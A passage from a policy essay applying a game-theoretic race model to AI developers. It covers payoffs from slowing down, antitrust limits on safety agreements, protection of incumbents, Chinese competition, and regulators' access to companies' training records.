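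The other two slow down a little, to between 35% and 46%, because speed becomes slightly less attractive to them. If the first developer slows to 0.06%, it has almost no chance of winning the prize, so each of the others has about a one-in-two chance instead of one in three. With the prize worth 300 and each company worth another 100, each of the two now expects 250 instead of 200 if there is no catastrophe. A month's head start over the one remaining serious rival is worth about 5.6 units, or 2.25% of 250. When all three were racing, it was worth 5 units, or 2.5% of 200.

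The model's payoff formula gives approximate figures for each developer's expected earnings, which Gan doesn't report. The figures account for the chance of catastrophe and discount later earnings.

| Situation | Expected value for each developer holding back | Expected value for each developer not holding back |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | None hold back | 48 |
| One slows to 10% | 47 | 67 |
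| One slows to 0.06% | 38 | 102 |
| Two keep to 0.06%, one races at 50% | 54 | 224 |
| All three keep to 0.06% | 159 | All hold back |

In this example, the first developer loses almost nothing by slowing to 10%, because the lower risk of catastrophe nearly makes up for its worse chance of winning. It would lose much more by slowing to 0.06%. In both cases, most of the benefit goes to its rivals. If the danger is anywhere near this high, companies that say they can't slow down alone may be exaggerating.

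The bottom two rows show why a promise would not be enough. All three developers do far better under a common rule than in a race, but each could raise its expected value from 159 to 224 by returning to full speed while the others kept their promise. The chance of catastrophe would then rise from 6% to about 39%.

The regulatory push that might work for exchanges is therefore unlikely to work for AI developers. The first exchange to switch to batches profits until others copy it, whereas the first developer to slow down mostly enriches its rivals. In principle, the rivals could compensate it, because if one developer slowed to 0.06%, it would lose 10 units and each of the others would gain 54. But antitrust law is meant to prevent companies from paying a competitor to hold back its product.

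### Antitrust law

American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing on prices or limiting what they produce, whatever reasons they give. Courts judge many other agreements by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They could see an agreement to develop AI more slowly as a limit on production, because it would delay better products, or as a safety standard, which they treat more leniently.

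Gan cites Department of Justice guidance that applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and to setting standards. Gan thinks the law can distinguish limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. The model has no prices, so it can't show whether customers would pay more. Although the companies in the accord agreed to discuss only safety standards, a law firm that Gan cites says even their regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

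In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Their suspicion is understandable, since companies that meet to discuss how fast to release products could easily discuss prices too.

A speed limit set by law would avoid much of the problem. When an exchange switches to processing orders in batches, tiny speed advantages stop benefiting trading firms, and the firms don't have to agree on anything. AI developers could likewise obey a public rule without negotiating it among themselves. They would need an exemption mainly if governments were too slow to act, which was the concern in the New York letter. Any exemption could be narrow and temporary, with officials present at the meetings and no discussion of prices or customers.

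### Protection for the companies already ahead

A rule that slows everyone equally leaves the leader in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies.

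The example above supports part of this criticism. Each developer's expected value more than triples under a common rule, so a purely selfish company would want one. But the value rises because the companies are much less likely to be destroyed along with everyone else, which benefits the public too. Neither a company's self-interest nor its expressions of concern, then, can prove whether a rule is good or bad.

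It is more useful to look at whom a rule restricts. A limit on how much computing power the largest developers use for research would mostly restrict the companies that asked for it, while an expensive licence for every new model would mostly keep out smaller ones. The distinction is less clear when a newcomer grows large enough to compete at the frontier. In Gan's model, each additional racing developer adds to the danger, so existing developers can sincerely argue for keeping newcomers out and also profit from doing so. That is a good reason not to let them decide who may join.

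Established exchanges defend the race in trading because they sell speed, but AI developers have to buy it. They are more like the three trading firms in the earlier example, which would all have kept more money if they had agreed to stay slow. Those most likely to resist a limit on AI may therefore be suppliers, investors and governments, along with developers that expect to catch up.

### Developers in China

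An American speed limit would not bind Chinese developers, whose best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed model. If they kept up their pace, a one-year delay for American companies would be about four times as long as it would take to erase that lead. In Gan's model, even a year's delay lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 47%, so a delay short enough to preserve the lead would probably do little to reduce the risk.

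In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a complete stop was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wanted the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls, and welcomed the two governments' plan for a hotline to report AI incidents.

The American lead may also last longer than simple subtraction suggests. Chinese developers learn from American models, so slower progress in America would probably slow them too, by an unknown amount. Export controls on advanced chips could lengthen the lead further, but they also give China a reason to distrust American proposals, since an agreement to slow down would seem to preserve America's advantage.

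An agreement between the United States and China doesn't require trust if both think the danger is high enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their model of two competing companies may also apply to the two countries. In it, trust matters mainly at intermediate levels of danger, where each side should slow down only if it expects the other to do the same. The model includes only each side's own losses from a disaster and its earnings beforehand. A government that thought defeat by its rival would be as bad as a catastrophe would be less willing to wait.

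### Seeing inside a company

Because AI research happens inside the companies, any limit on its pace depends on somebody being able to check how they use their computers.

Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. They would assess how models are trained as well as the finished products, so they could notice a dangerous project months before any release. The accord's outside auditors might do something similar, but they couldn't enforce a pace without a speed limit.

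Such access is still voluntary, though. A developer can send its evaluators away or restrict what they publish, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

Trading offers a precedent for giving outsiders stronger rights to information. Researchers could count London's speed races only because Britain's financial regulator had the legal power to demand the trading messages. An AI regulator would need a right to records of computing use, training runs and unreleased models, including records a company would rather not show. It would also have to protect those records, since a leak could give a rival or another country much of the lead that the company had agreed not to extend.
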